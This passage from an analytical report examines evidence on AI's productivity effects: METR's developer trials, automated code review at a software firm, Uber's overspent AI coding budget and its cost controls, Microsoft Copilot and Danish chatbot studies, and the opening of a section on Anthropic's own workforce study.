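But code passes through five further stages after somebody writes it, and the gain shrinks along the way. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing. Starting from the measured 228% rise in lines of code, the model predicts gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for projects (14%) and 9% for releases (10%). In this model, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only a little over 9%, so autocomplete had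 already delivered nearly all the gain in releases that writing code faster could bring.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling. If the model is roughly right, the agents must also have helped with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion because the agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests were much larger than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

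The elasticity is a rough estimate based on five measured effects of a 2022 tool, and the model assumes it is the same at every stage. The ceiling is very sensitive to this estimate. In the equal-weights example, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the ceiling from 26% to 100%, and an elasticity of 1 would remove it.

Holding human work fixed also understates the possible gain, because a firm can shift people to other tasks. In the equal-weights example, suppose AI doubles *A* and the firm also raises *H* by 20%, perhaps by asking developers to spend some of their saved hours on review. Output then rises by 42%, twice the gain from AI alone. A manager who knows only how much faster the team writes code can't tell which of these gains to expect.

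### Developers who were slower but felt faster

Even the speed of coding is harder to measure than it looks. The best-known warning is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and had strict standards. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, 246 in all, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025.

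The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. A firm that relied on the developers' estimates would have planned for faster work when AI was slowing them down.

The slowdown is an old result from people who had years of knowledge of their own code and used tools that developers have since replaced. Its plausible range ran from 2% to 39%. The trial also had some of the problems that later overwhelmed its successor. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

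METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

By then the people who gained most from AI were dropping out. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks by hand, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

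Leaving out a few tasks like that can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves a tenth of the time, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. The total saving is 52%, but it falls to 10% if the big task is left out. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Timing the work had also become harder, since some developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked.

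The true saving could still be smaller than such examples suggest. If a developer would never have started the 20-hour task without AI, then AI has not saved 18 hours. It has produced something worth at least 2 hours of effort, and possibly not much more. METR asked about speed and value separately in its May 2026 survey for this kind of reason, and it warns that people find complex numerical questions hard to answer accurately (METR, 2026).

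### Review by machine, and deciding what to build

Review is largely reading, which AI can also do, so better models might ease the bottleneck. The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its technology chief announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when monthly pull requests per active developer reached 44, up from 21 before the announcement.

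The company achieved this partly by relying more on automated review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. They left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half without comment.

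Two measures of code quality showed no clear decline. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss security holes, breakdowns and code that becomes harder to maintain.

Other data suggest that some of this damage is real. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from Faros AI, an engineering-analytics company, on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. Faros tracks many companies, while the one that He and colleagues studied is closer to a best case because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. That company's spending on Claude Code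 rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month.

AI may have caused only part of the doubling. He et al. compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came from a rise in everyone's output in early 2026, which AI may or may not have caused. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, so a bank or insurer with decades of old code should probably expect a smaller gain than a start-up.

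He et al. and Demirer et al. disagree about the role of better models. At the company, AI users gained no more than non-users after three major model releases in 2025 and 2026, and their output rose with their past use of AI. On GitHub, the effect among Claude Code's earliest adopters levelled off for months and then jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, which suggests that the model mattered more than practice. The GitHub evidence seems stronger on this point, because only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison, and the company estimate would miss any improvement that reached everybody at once. If better models do matter more, these studies are already somewhat out of date, since their data end in spring 2026.

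Better models should therefore ease the bottleneck at review, at least for firms willing to let software approve code. The bottleneck remains even at Anthropic, which has organised much of its engineering around agents. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code. She said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but that verification, review and security now do.

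If AI takes over those stages as well, firms will still have to decide what to build. That limit could be harder to remove, because a better model can check whether code works much more easily than it can find out whether customers want the feature. The app marketplaces already hint at this, since their new apps got through every stage of production and total use still did not rise. These marketplaces are an extreme case because anyone can publish there without a single customer. A company that sells software to other businesses often has a list of features its clients have requested, and for some time it may only need to build them faster.

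The best use of the saved hours depends on which limit a firm has reached. In an MIT Sloan interview described in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. A firm can retrain developers or hire people for that work, or it can keep everyone in their current roles and form more teams to take on more projects. More teams make sense only if there are enough projects worth doing. A firm whose customers already have most of the features they want will get more from cutting its development budget, and its developers have more reason to worry about their jobs.

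## Uber: an AI bill that outran its budget

Uber, the American ride-hailing and delivery company, badly underestimated the cost of writing code with AI agents. Its engineers used up the 2026 budget for AI coding tools in about four months. Uber then capped each employee's spending and reworked its agents to run more cheaply. In September, it announced that it was cutting about a tenth of its staff.

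### From leaderboards to spending caps

Uber had encouraged the spending. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports that the company urged employees to use AI tools, particularly Claude Code, as much as possible, and ranked engineers on leaderboards by usage. An engineer could climb the rankings by running agents on unnecessary work. Early in 2026, over 90% of Uber's more than 5,000 engineers used AI tools every month and the company ran 60,000 agent tasks a week, according to AAIF's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*.

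In April 2026 Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, revealed that the company had already used up its AI coding budget for the year. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) describes the budget as covering all AI coding tools, while *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as covering Claude Code alone. Uber has not published the amount. If Uber had planned to spend evenly over the year, running out after four months means it spent three times as fast as planned.

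Uber's executives disagreed in public about what the AI spending had achieved. In early May the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code and that AI was creating "employees with superpowers". Later that month Andrew Macdonald, the president and chief operating officer, said on a podcast that he could not connect the rising use of Claude Code to more useful features for customers, which made the spending harder to justify.

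On 2 June Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, so an employee with two tools could spend $3,000. Employees can exceed the cap with permission, according to The American Bazaar. In a blog post of the same title about the Bloomberg article, Willison (2026) finds the overspending unsurprising, because Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

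By August the company sounded more confident. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that nearly all engineers now used AI coding tools and that code output per engineer had doubled, though he added that there was "a lot more nuance" to this measure. The executives' statements can all be true, because engineers can write more code without finishing much more software. Krishnamurthy gave no figure for useful features, which was Macdonald's measure and is the closest of the three to what Uber can sell.

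### Why the bill has no natural ceiling

A firm knows months ahead roughly what it will pay in salaries, and what an ordinary software licence will cost. A licence priced at $25 per user per month costs $1.5 million a year for 5,000 users, however much they use the program. But AI suppliers increasingly charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of a word, for both the text a user sends and the text the model returns.

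A million tokens cost $2 to $8, according to *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion article by Cohen and Joe Mohen (2026). An office worker who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day uses about $6 worth a month. Agents use far more, because they read files, check their own work and try again without anyone typing.

Uday Kiran Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, breaks the company's bill into six factors. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, gives this formula:

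*total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token*

A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent. Each turn starts with an instruction, and the agent may send the model several requests to carry it out. If each of the first five factors grows by 20%, the bill grows 2.5-fold even if the price per token stays the same. A forecast of an AI bill therefore has the same weakness as a forecast of a saving, because both multiply uncertain numbers.

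Long tasks are particularly expensive because the agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens. Over 10 steps the agent sends 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275,000 tokens. Over 20 steps it sends 1,050,000, nearly four times as many. Agents can also take different routes to the same result. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, says the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another (Estrada, 2026, *Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*).

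Under a flat fee, the supplier bears the cost of heavy use. Willison says he pays Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each and uses about $1,000 worth of tokens from each, on individual subscriptions that large companies can't buy. Suppliers have been moving away from flat fees for businesses. Angelo reports that Anthropic switched to charging for use. According to Stanciuc, GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new Copilot customers because agents were using more than its prices could cover. These changes move the risk of heavy use from the supplier to the customer.

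AI was getting much cheaper during this period. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. A firm saves that much only if it keeps buying the same capability and doesn't use more of it. Uber kept upgrading its models, and its agents' weekly requests grew 9.4-fold between February and mid-August. A 13-fold fall over a year is about 3.6-fold over six months. Even if Uber had kept the same capability and received the full price cut, 9.4 times as many requests of the same size would have made its bill about 2.6 times as large.

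Other companies have had the same experience. Rogelberg reports that the consultancy Bain found token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. It occurs when the price elasticity of demand is above 1, as it once was for cotton cloth. But some of the growth in token use would have happened without the price cut, because the agents of 2025 could do work that earlier tools could not.

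### How much time AI has to save to pay for itself

Uber's cap of $1,500 a month comes to $18,000 a year for one tool. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that the firms most committed to AI spend around $7,500 per employee a month, or $90,000 a year (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Ramp's figure is an average, whereas many Uber employees probably never reach their cap.

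The table compares these sums with the annual cost of two hypothetical employees, an engineer at $300,000 and a clerk at $60,000. It also shows how many hours AI would have to save each of them in a 40-hour week to cover its cost.

| AI spending per employee per year | Engineer ($300,000) | Clerk ($60,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $72 (30 chatbot questions a day) | 0.02%, under 1 minute | 0.12%, 3 minutes |
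| $18,000 (Uber's cap, one tool) | 6%, 2.4 hours | 30%, 12 hours |
| $36,000 (Uber's cap, two tools) | 12%, 4.8 hours | 60%, 24 hours |
| $90,000 (Ramp's heaviest users) | 30%, 12 hours | 150%, 60 hours |

The engineer's figures are realistic for Uber. Willison cites median pay of $330,000 for Uber's US software engineers, so the cap on two tools is about 11% of pay. An engineer can plausibly save 2.4 hours a week with a coding agent, but the firm also has to put those hours to use. If it uses only half of them, every threshold in the table doubles, and a clerk with an $18,000 agent has to save 24 hours a week.

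The clerk's chatbot recovers its cost almost at once, so AI is a poor investment in low-paid office work only when the AI is expensive. But automating a clerk's whole job, rather than answering the clerk's questions, requires agents that run for much longer. The firm then pays the same price per token as one automating an engineer's work, but replaces labour that costs a fifth as much.

The same difference affects single tasks. Hämäläinen's rule of thumb is that an agent is worth using if it succeeds more than 10% of the time on a task that takes a person an hour to do and six minutes to check. This leaves out the cost of tokens. At 2,000 hours a year, the engineer costs $150 an hour and the clerk $30, so six minutes of checking cost $15 and $3. If each attempt uses $1 of tokens, the agent has to succeed 11% of the time for the engineer and 13% for the clerk. If each attempt uses $30 of tokens,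 the engineer's threshold rises to 30%. For the clerk, the tokens alone then cost as much as the hour of work, and checking adds $3, so the agent loses money even if it never fails.

For Uber as a whole, the AI bill is probably small. *Uber Burned Through Its 2026 AI Budget in Four Months* (2026), a page from the software vendor CloudEagle, gives the only estimate, which comes from outside Uber: $500 to $2,000 per engineer a month. With 5,000 engineers, that would be $30 million to $120 million a year. Uber spent $951 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the AI bill would equal roughly 1% to 3% of the year's research and development spending, and about 0.2% of Uber's total costs at most. The estimate leaves out staff who aren't engineers, but even a bill several times larger would hardly affect Uber's profit. AI spending would affect profit much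 sooner at a company whose main cost is programmers.

### How Uber held the bill steady

On 27 August Medisetty published an account of how Uber had brought its spending under control. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) covered it the same day. The cost of each piece of AI work had fallen, but the total bill had been roughly stable since April and was still higher than in February, so the headline is only partly right.

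The number of engineers and other staff using AI agents each week had grown sevenfold since February. With the model held fixed, the cost of 1,000 requests had fallen by almost 34% from its peak, and the cost of a session by 52% from its peak in June. Session costs may have fallen partly because newer users were giving agents smaller jobs.

A 34% cut in the cost of a request lets a firm make about 50% more requests for the same money. If Uber's requests grew faster than that after April, which seems likely, the rest of the saving had to come from another source. Cheaper models are the obvious candidate, as Krishnamurthy said in Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) the company had moved some tasks to lower-cost models or to open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

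Uber chooses models by testing them on its own work. For its code-review agent, for example, engineers collected real pull requests with known bugs and compared how many bugs each model found and how much it cost. They switched to a model that did better and cost much less. When an agent splits a job among helper agents, the helpers now run on a cheaper model unless the engineer chooses otherwise.

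Many of the other savings came from sending the model less text. An agent with more than 100 tools, such as connections to databases and messaging programs, used to send the model 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of tool descriptions at every turn. Now it looks up a tool only when it needs one. Uber also has agents shorten the conversation once it reaches 400,000 tokens, even if the model could handle a million. In one test, an agent used 1.4 million tokens when it fetched 50 rows from a wide database table through the model, but only 900 tokens when it ran a short script and returned a summary.

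Uber also saved money by matching its caching settings to how its engineers work. Caching lets customers store text that an agent will send again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal rate to store text for five minutes, twice the normal rate to store it for an hour, and a tenth of the normal rate each time the agent rereads it. If an engineer sends five messages ten minutes apart, five-minute storage expires before each new message, so the firm pays the 1.25 rate five times, or 6.25 times the normal price of sending the text once. With one-hour storage, it pays 2 + (4 × 0.1), or 2.4 times the normal price. Uber's engineers often leave a session idle for more than five minutes, so the company switched them to one-hour storage. It kept five-minute storage for helper agents, which work without breaks, so five messages would cost only 1.25 + (4 × 0.1), or 1.65 times the normal price.

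Engineers can now see the running cost of a session on their screens, and a dashboard flags waste. In Medisetty's example, it finds $1,214 of possible savings in $4,162 of spending, or 29%. Uber has also changed its spending limits. Medisetty describes a single allowance shared across all the tools that engineers use directly, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% and a manager's approval needed for more. This is more sensible than a separate cap on each tool, which an engineer can get round by switching to another tool.

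Uber supplied most of these figures and chose the examples. It also has thousands of engineers, so it can spare some to study its token use. A firm with 20 programmers would have to rely on its suppliers for most of these savings, and suppliers earn more when customers use more tokens.

### The September job cuts

On 2 September Uber said it would lay off about 3,300 employees, or 10% of its staff. *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID* (Sriram, 2026) reports that Khosrowshahi wanted fewer layers of management and faster decisions as self-driving taxis begin to compete with Uber's drivers. He did not blame AI for the cuts. *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (Axios, 2026) reports that many of the cuts affect middle managers, including those with only one or two direct reports.

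AI had already affected hiring, however. In August Krishnamurthy said that Uber was hiring fewer people than planned, partly because of productivity gains from AI and partly because of organisational changes. About a week after announcing the layoffs, Khosrowshahi said at a conference that AI was partly responsible for "real tailwinds" in productivity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Uber’s CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price*). These statements suggest that AI reduced employment at Uber mainly by reducing hiring, much as at Klarna. Uber has less reason than Salesforce to exaggerate AI's role, because it does not sell AI agents.

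Uber also doesn't seem to have cut the jobs to pay for its AI. Assuming each job cost $150,000 a year, the layoffs would save about $500 million a year, more than four times the top of CloudEagle's range for the AI bill. Khosrowshahi said Uber would put the savings into lower prices, a wider selection and growth. Customers would hardly notice the lower prices. Uber handles about 4.1 billion trips a quarter, including deliveries, so spending the whole $500 million on price cuts would take only about 3 cents off each one.

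In the third quarter of 2026, customers' total spending on Uber's services rose 20% from a year earlier to $59.8 billion, and its adjusted operating profit rose 38% to $2.3 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). The layoffs can't explain much of this growth, because they came late in the quarter and adjusted operating profit had grown 40% in the quarter before. It is just as hard to credit AI, because lower insurance costs and a 16% rise in trips affected profit at the same time.

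### The case against rationing

Other companies also changed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T began limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, that Meta was reportedly restraining staff spending on AI tools, and that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard like Uber's. Uber's overspending and caps therefore look typical of large companies that pushed their staff to use AI. Its high salaries are less typical, and they make a given token bill easier to justify than it would be at a company that pays less.

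Cohen and Mohen argue that firms should not ration AI, because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but may never catch up with rivals that used AI more. They want managers to compare the cost of finished work with and without AI. When one of their companies needed a website, an agency asked for $60,000. Three employees who had never built a website finished it in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. Even with labour at $1,000 per person per day, the total would be under $10,000.

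Their measure is good, and McKinsey's partners also recommend judging agents by the cost of a task rather than the price of a token. But the examples are successes that two businessmen chose from their own work, and one good website doesn't show that the next thousand dollars of tokens would be equally well spent. Uber's $1,500 cap also wouldn't have stopped the project, which cost a few hundred dollars.

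A much lower limit could have. Cohen reports that in October the consultancy Accenture began paying centrally for $29 of Claude use per employee a month and charging anything above that to a client project or other budget. Accenture denies that this is a firm limit. Some of its employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. In nearly every case Accenture examined, it found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for most of the bill. A uniform limit falls almost entirely on those few, who may include both the firm's most productive people and its most wasteful, and a manager can't tell them apart by their token counts.

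## Office assistants: saved time that does not show in output

Most office staff outside customer support and software spend their days on emails, meetings and documents. AI assistants save them time, but researchers have found it much harder to detect resulting changes in output, pay or staffing. Few firms measure what this work produces, whereas support centres count solved problems and software teams count releases.

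### Less email, but just as many meetings

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a language model inside Outlook (email), Word (documents) and Teams (video meetings). It is a different product from the coding tool GitHub Copilot. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested it at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. The firms enrolled 7,137 workers and gave a randomly chosen half of them the tool for six months. Microsoft's programs recorded how long people spent on each activity, but the researchers could not see what anyone wrote.

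Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, averaged over everyone who received it, including the tenth who never used it. In a later version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report that the 80% who used Copilot saved two hours a week in the second half of the trial, or 5% of a 40-hour week. In the earlier version, the estimate was 3.6 hours a week for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. That estimate is probably too high because it was calculated as if occasional users had saved nothing.

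Workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as before. They spent just as long in meetings, even though they used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program. They also did not complete significantly more documents.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that AI may make meetings more useful, so that people hold more of them and use up the time they save. The companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found as many firms with a significant fall in meeting time as with a significant rise, so an average near zero could hide real changes. But Dillon and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that some habits can't change unless other people agree. A worker needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten the weekly team meeting, though not to change how she handles her inbox. Workers with Copilot became slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which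 they could do alone, while the time they spent in recurring meetings stayed the same.

If this is right, a firm that gives everyone Copilot and then cancels some meetings could gain more than the trial suggests. The trial couldn't test that, because the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were similar in teams where more people had it, but even in those teams only 37% of close colleagues had it.

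### No change in Danish pay or hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for the saved time in official records. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, office clerks, teachers, marketing professionals and software developers. They took each person's monthly pay and hours up to December 2024 from Statistics Denmark's registers. They used difference-in-differences to compare how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since ChatGPT's release.

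Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working hours, or 14 minutes a day. The average ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. Users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, and the gap did not widen afterwards. The estimated effects on pay and hours are close to zero, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. Of the users, 97.7% said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

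Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Total hours did not diverge by more than 2%, and jobs for young workers declined no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. But the comparison of total hours might have missed an effect even if employers had cut an hour of paid work for every hour saved. Encouragement raised the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot by about 36 percentage points. If each extra user saves 3% of their hours, an encouraging workplace saves only about 1% more time than the others, or perhaps 2% if its staff also use chatbots more often. The comparison of individual pay is a stricter test, because it would have detected a 3% gain that reached users in full.

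The study could not measure output because its data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Danish firms may have produced more with the same hours and kept the proceeds.

Job changes are the one exception to the null results. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and the pay of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed Danes. But people often change occupation for better pay, and most of the comparison group had not changed occupation, so AI may have contributed little to the faster growth.

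### Where a saved half-hour goes

Among Danish users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, and 29% said they spent more time on the task that AI sped up. Fewer than 10% mentioned breaks or leisure, though the true share may be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit resting at work. In Microsoft's records, nearly a quarter of the email time that Copilot saved fell outside normal working hours, which suggests that some of the gain becomes free time. Salaried workers are better off if they stop answering email at night, but their employer's wage bill stays the same.

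Saved time could raise output if people spend it on other tasks. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the amount or mix of work people did, though their records cover only a few kinds of work. Regular Copilot users also gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes, and they may have used this time to think better, which computer logs would not capture.

About 53% of the Danish users said chatbots had improved the quality of their work. The firm earns more from this if customers will pay for the improvement or if it prevents expensive mistakes, but a clearer internal memo, for example, may do neither.

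AI also creates work. Among chatbot users, 8% had taken on new tasks because of the tools where employers had done nothing to promote them, compared with roughly 17% where employers had promoted them. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content with AI, 35% involved checking its output or ensuring that its use followed the rules, and about a quarter involved building AI into the workplace, such as writing a policy on its use. A tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, and so saved no time with one, still had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

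*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the UK's Department for Business and Trade, shows how much a reported time saving can shrink when evaluators count the extra work. The department gave 1,000 staff a Copilot licence in late 2024, and 300 of them provided usable diaries covering about a week. They recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

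| Average hours saved per task | Staff's own estimate | After deducting unused output | After also deducting extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising or transcribing meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Making slides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Creating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The saving on drafting shrinks only slightly, because staff had to write those documents anyway and mostly used what Copilot gave them. The saving on data analysis falls by more than two-thirds. The last column assigns no value to extra tasks, which is harsh because a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted may be useful. But it is the right column for forecasting costs, because extra tasks take up paid time without replacing any work the employer was already paying for.

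Checking can use up more of the saving. Staff said that presentations took longer with Copilot in 30% of cases, though emails took less time in 51% of cases. The department also watched 11 people do short test tasks. Those with Copilot made slides in about 11 minutes instead of 18, but they scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it scored 5. On reports, Copilot users did better work and took 13 minutes instead of 42 to write a summary. Eleven people are far too few for firm conclusions, but a firm that timed only the making of the slides would have recorded a large saving without counting the time needed to redo them.

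The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, although it collected little data on this. Some staff spent the time on policy work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

### Why scattered minutes rarely cut costs

In late 2024, 20,000 government employees received licences for the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. They said that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025). In total, that is about 8,700 hours a day, or the working time of about 1,080 people on eight-hour days. But the government can't cut 1,080 jobs as a result, because the saving is spread across 20,000 jobs, at about 5% of each.

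Whether a firm can cut a job depends on how many people do the same work. Suppose 100 people each save 5% of their time, which adds up to five jobs. If they all take work from one queue, 95 people can do the work of 100. If they work in ten teams of ten, and each team does different work, every team saves half a job and none can spare anyone. A team can spare one person only when its members' savings add up to a full job. That takes 20 interchangeable people at a saving of 5%, but only five at 20%, when each team of ten could lose two.

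A small change in team size or in the tool can therefore take a firm from using none of the saved time to using almost all of it. This makes the share of saved time used one of the hardest factors to forecast, and a manager who applies an average from other firms will often be badly wrong.

Firms find it much easier to use the time AI saves when it removes a whole task from one role. If two clerks each spend half the week matching invoices to orders and AI takes over the matching, it saves 40 hours a week, and one clerk can do the remaining work. An assistant that saves two hours a week for each of 20 people in different jobs also saves 40 hours, but the firm still needs all 20 people.

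A growing firm can make better use of scattered minutes. If a team of ten saves 5% of its time and its workload grows by 5%, it can put off its next hire. The gain appears as slower hiring, much as it did at Uber. A firm can also pool similar work from several teams, although reorganising costs money and again needs people's agreement.

A cheap assistant can still be worth buying even if the firm's costs do not fall. For the $60,000 clerk in the Uber comparison, two saved hours a week are worth about $260 a month, so a $25 monthly licence pays for itself if the firm puts a tenth of that time to use.

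### Uneven use, and whether heavier use changes the result

Firms in the Copilot trial differed widely in how much their workers used it. The average worker with access used it in 41% of weeks, but the average ranged from 6.3% at the firm with the lowest use to 75% at the firm with the highest. Which firm people worked for accounted for about a quarter of the variation in individual use, while industry accounted for less than 5%. A firm therefore can't predict its own use, let alone its gain, from its industry's average.

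More recent data also show large differences inside firms. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, up to March 2026. All five authors work for OpenAI as staff or paid contractors. US public companies that adopted the product had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for those that did not. Among adopters, however, larger companies used it less per employee.

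Early-career workers who used ChatGPT sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. If people who send more messages save more time, early-career workers save the most time per user, but their hours cost the firm least. They also made up only 7% of active users at the average firm, compared with 24% for managers and directors, so they may account for a small part of the total time saved.

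Chatterji and colleagues also found that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for these organisations grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among those that had already adopted it by June 2025. This growth supports the objection that the Danish and British results come from light use of old tools. In the pilot at the Department for Business and Trade, the average licence holder used Copilot only about once per working day.

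Light use is unlikely to be the main reason that pay didn't move in the Danish data. Humlum and Vestergaard looked separately at people who used chatbots every day and people who saved more than an hour, an eighth of a normal working day, on the days they used them. Neither group's pay grew faster than that of non-users. Pay and employment also didn't change detectably at workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained staff to use them. At those workplaces, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 28% used one daily. The result is weaker evidence about firms' gains, since an employer can benefit from faster work without paying more for it.

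The other half of the objection is harder to dismiss, because even people who used a chatbot daily in 2024 had a less capable tool than today's AI agents, which can complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day. An agent that takes over a whole task saves time in larger blocks, which firms can use more easily. The best evidence so far on such tools comes from software teams, and it is mixed. Chen and Stratton measured an increase in code, but it did not clearly lead to more finished tasks.

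Humlum and Vestergaard think firms may still be in an early stage, paying for training, oversight and new ways of working before they see a return. The many new tasks that involve building AI into the workplace fit this view, but they also fit a more pessimistic one, in which managing AI permanently uses up part of the time it saves. Later Danish records could help distinguish the two, especially if they include firms' output. If the first view is right, workplaces that invested early should start to produce more per hour than others, even if their staff numbers stay the same.

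## Anthropic's own workforce: a company organised around AI agents

Anthropic has organised its work around AI far more thoroughly than the Danish employers had in 2024. Its AI agents join conversations on Slack, a workplace messaging program, and work for lawyers and accountants as well as programmers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to output, hiring and the working day.

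Anthropic published the study and sells the product involved. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned, in the Guardian, the study's framing and the motives behind it, with a stock-market listing possibly weeks away. Outsiders can't reproduce the results, because Anthropic released only totals and charts. But few companies record their own work in such detail, and not all the findings make Anthropic look good.

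### More agent hours and more output

Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, staff surveys and 17 interviews. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio counts only interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs, so it leaves out agents that run on their own.

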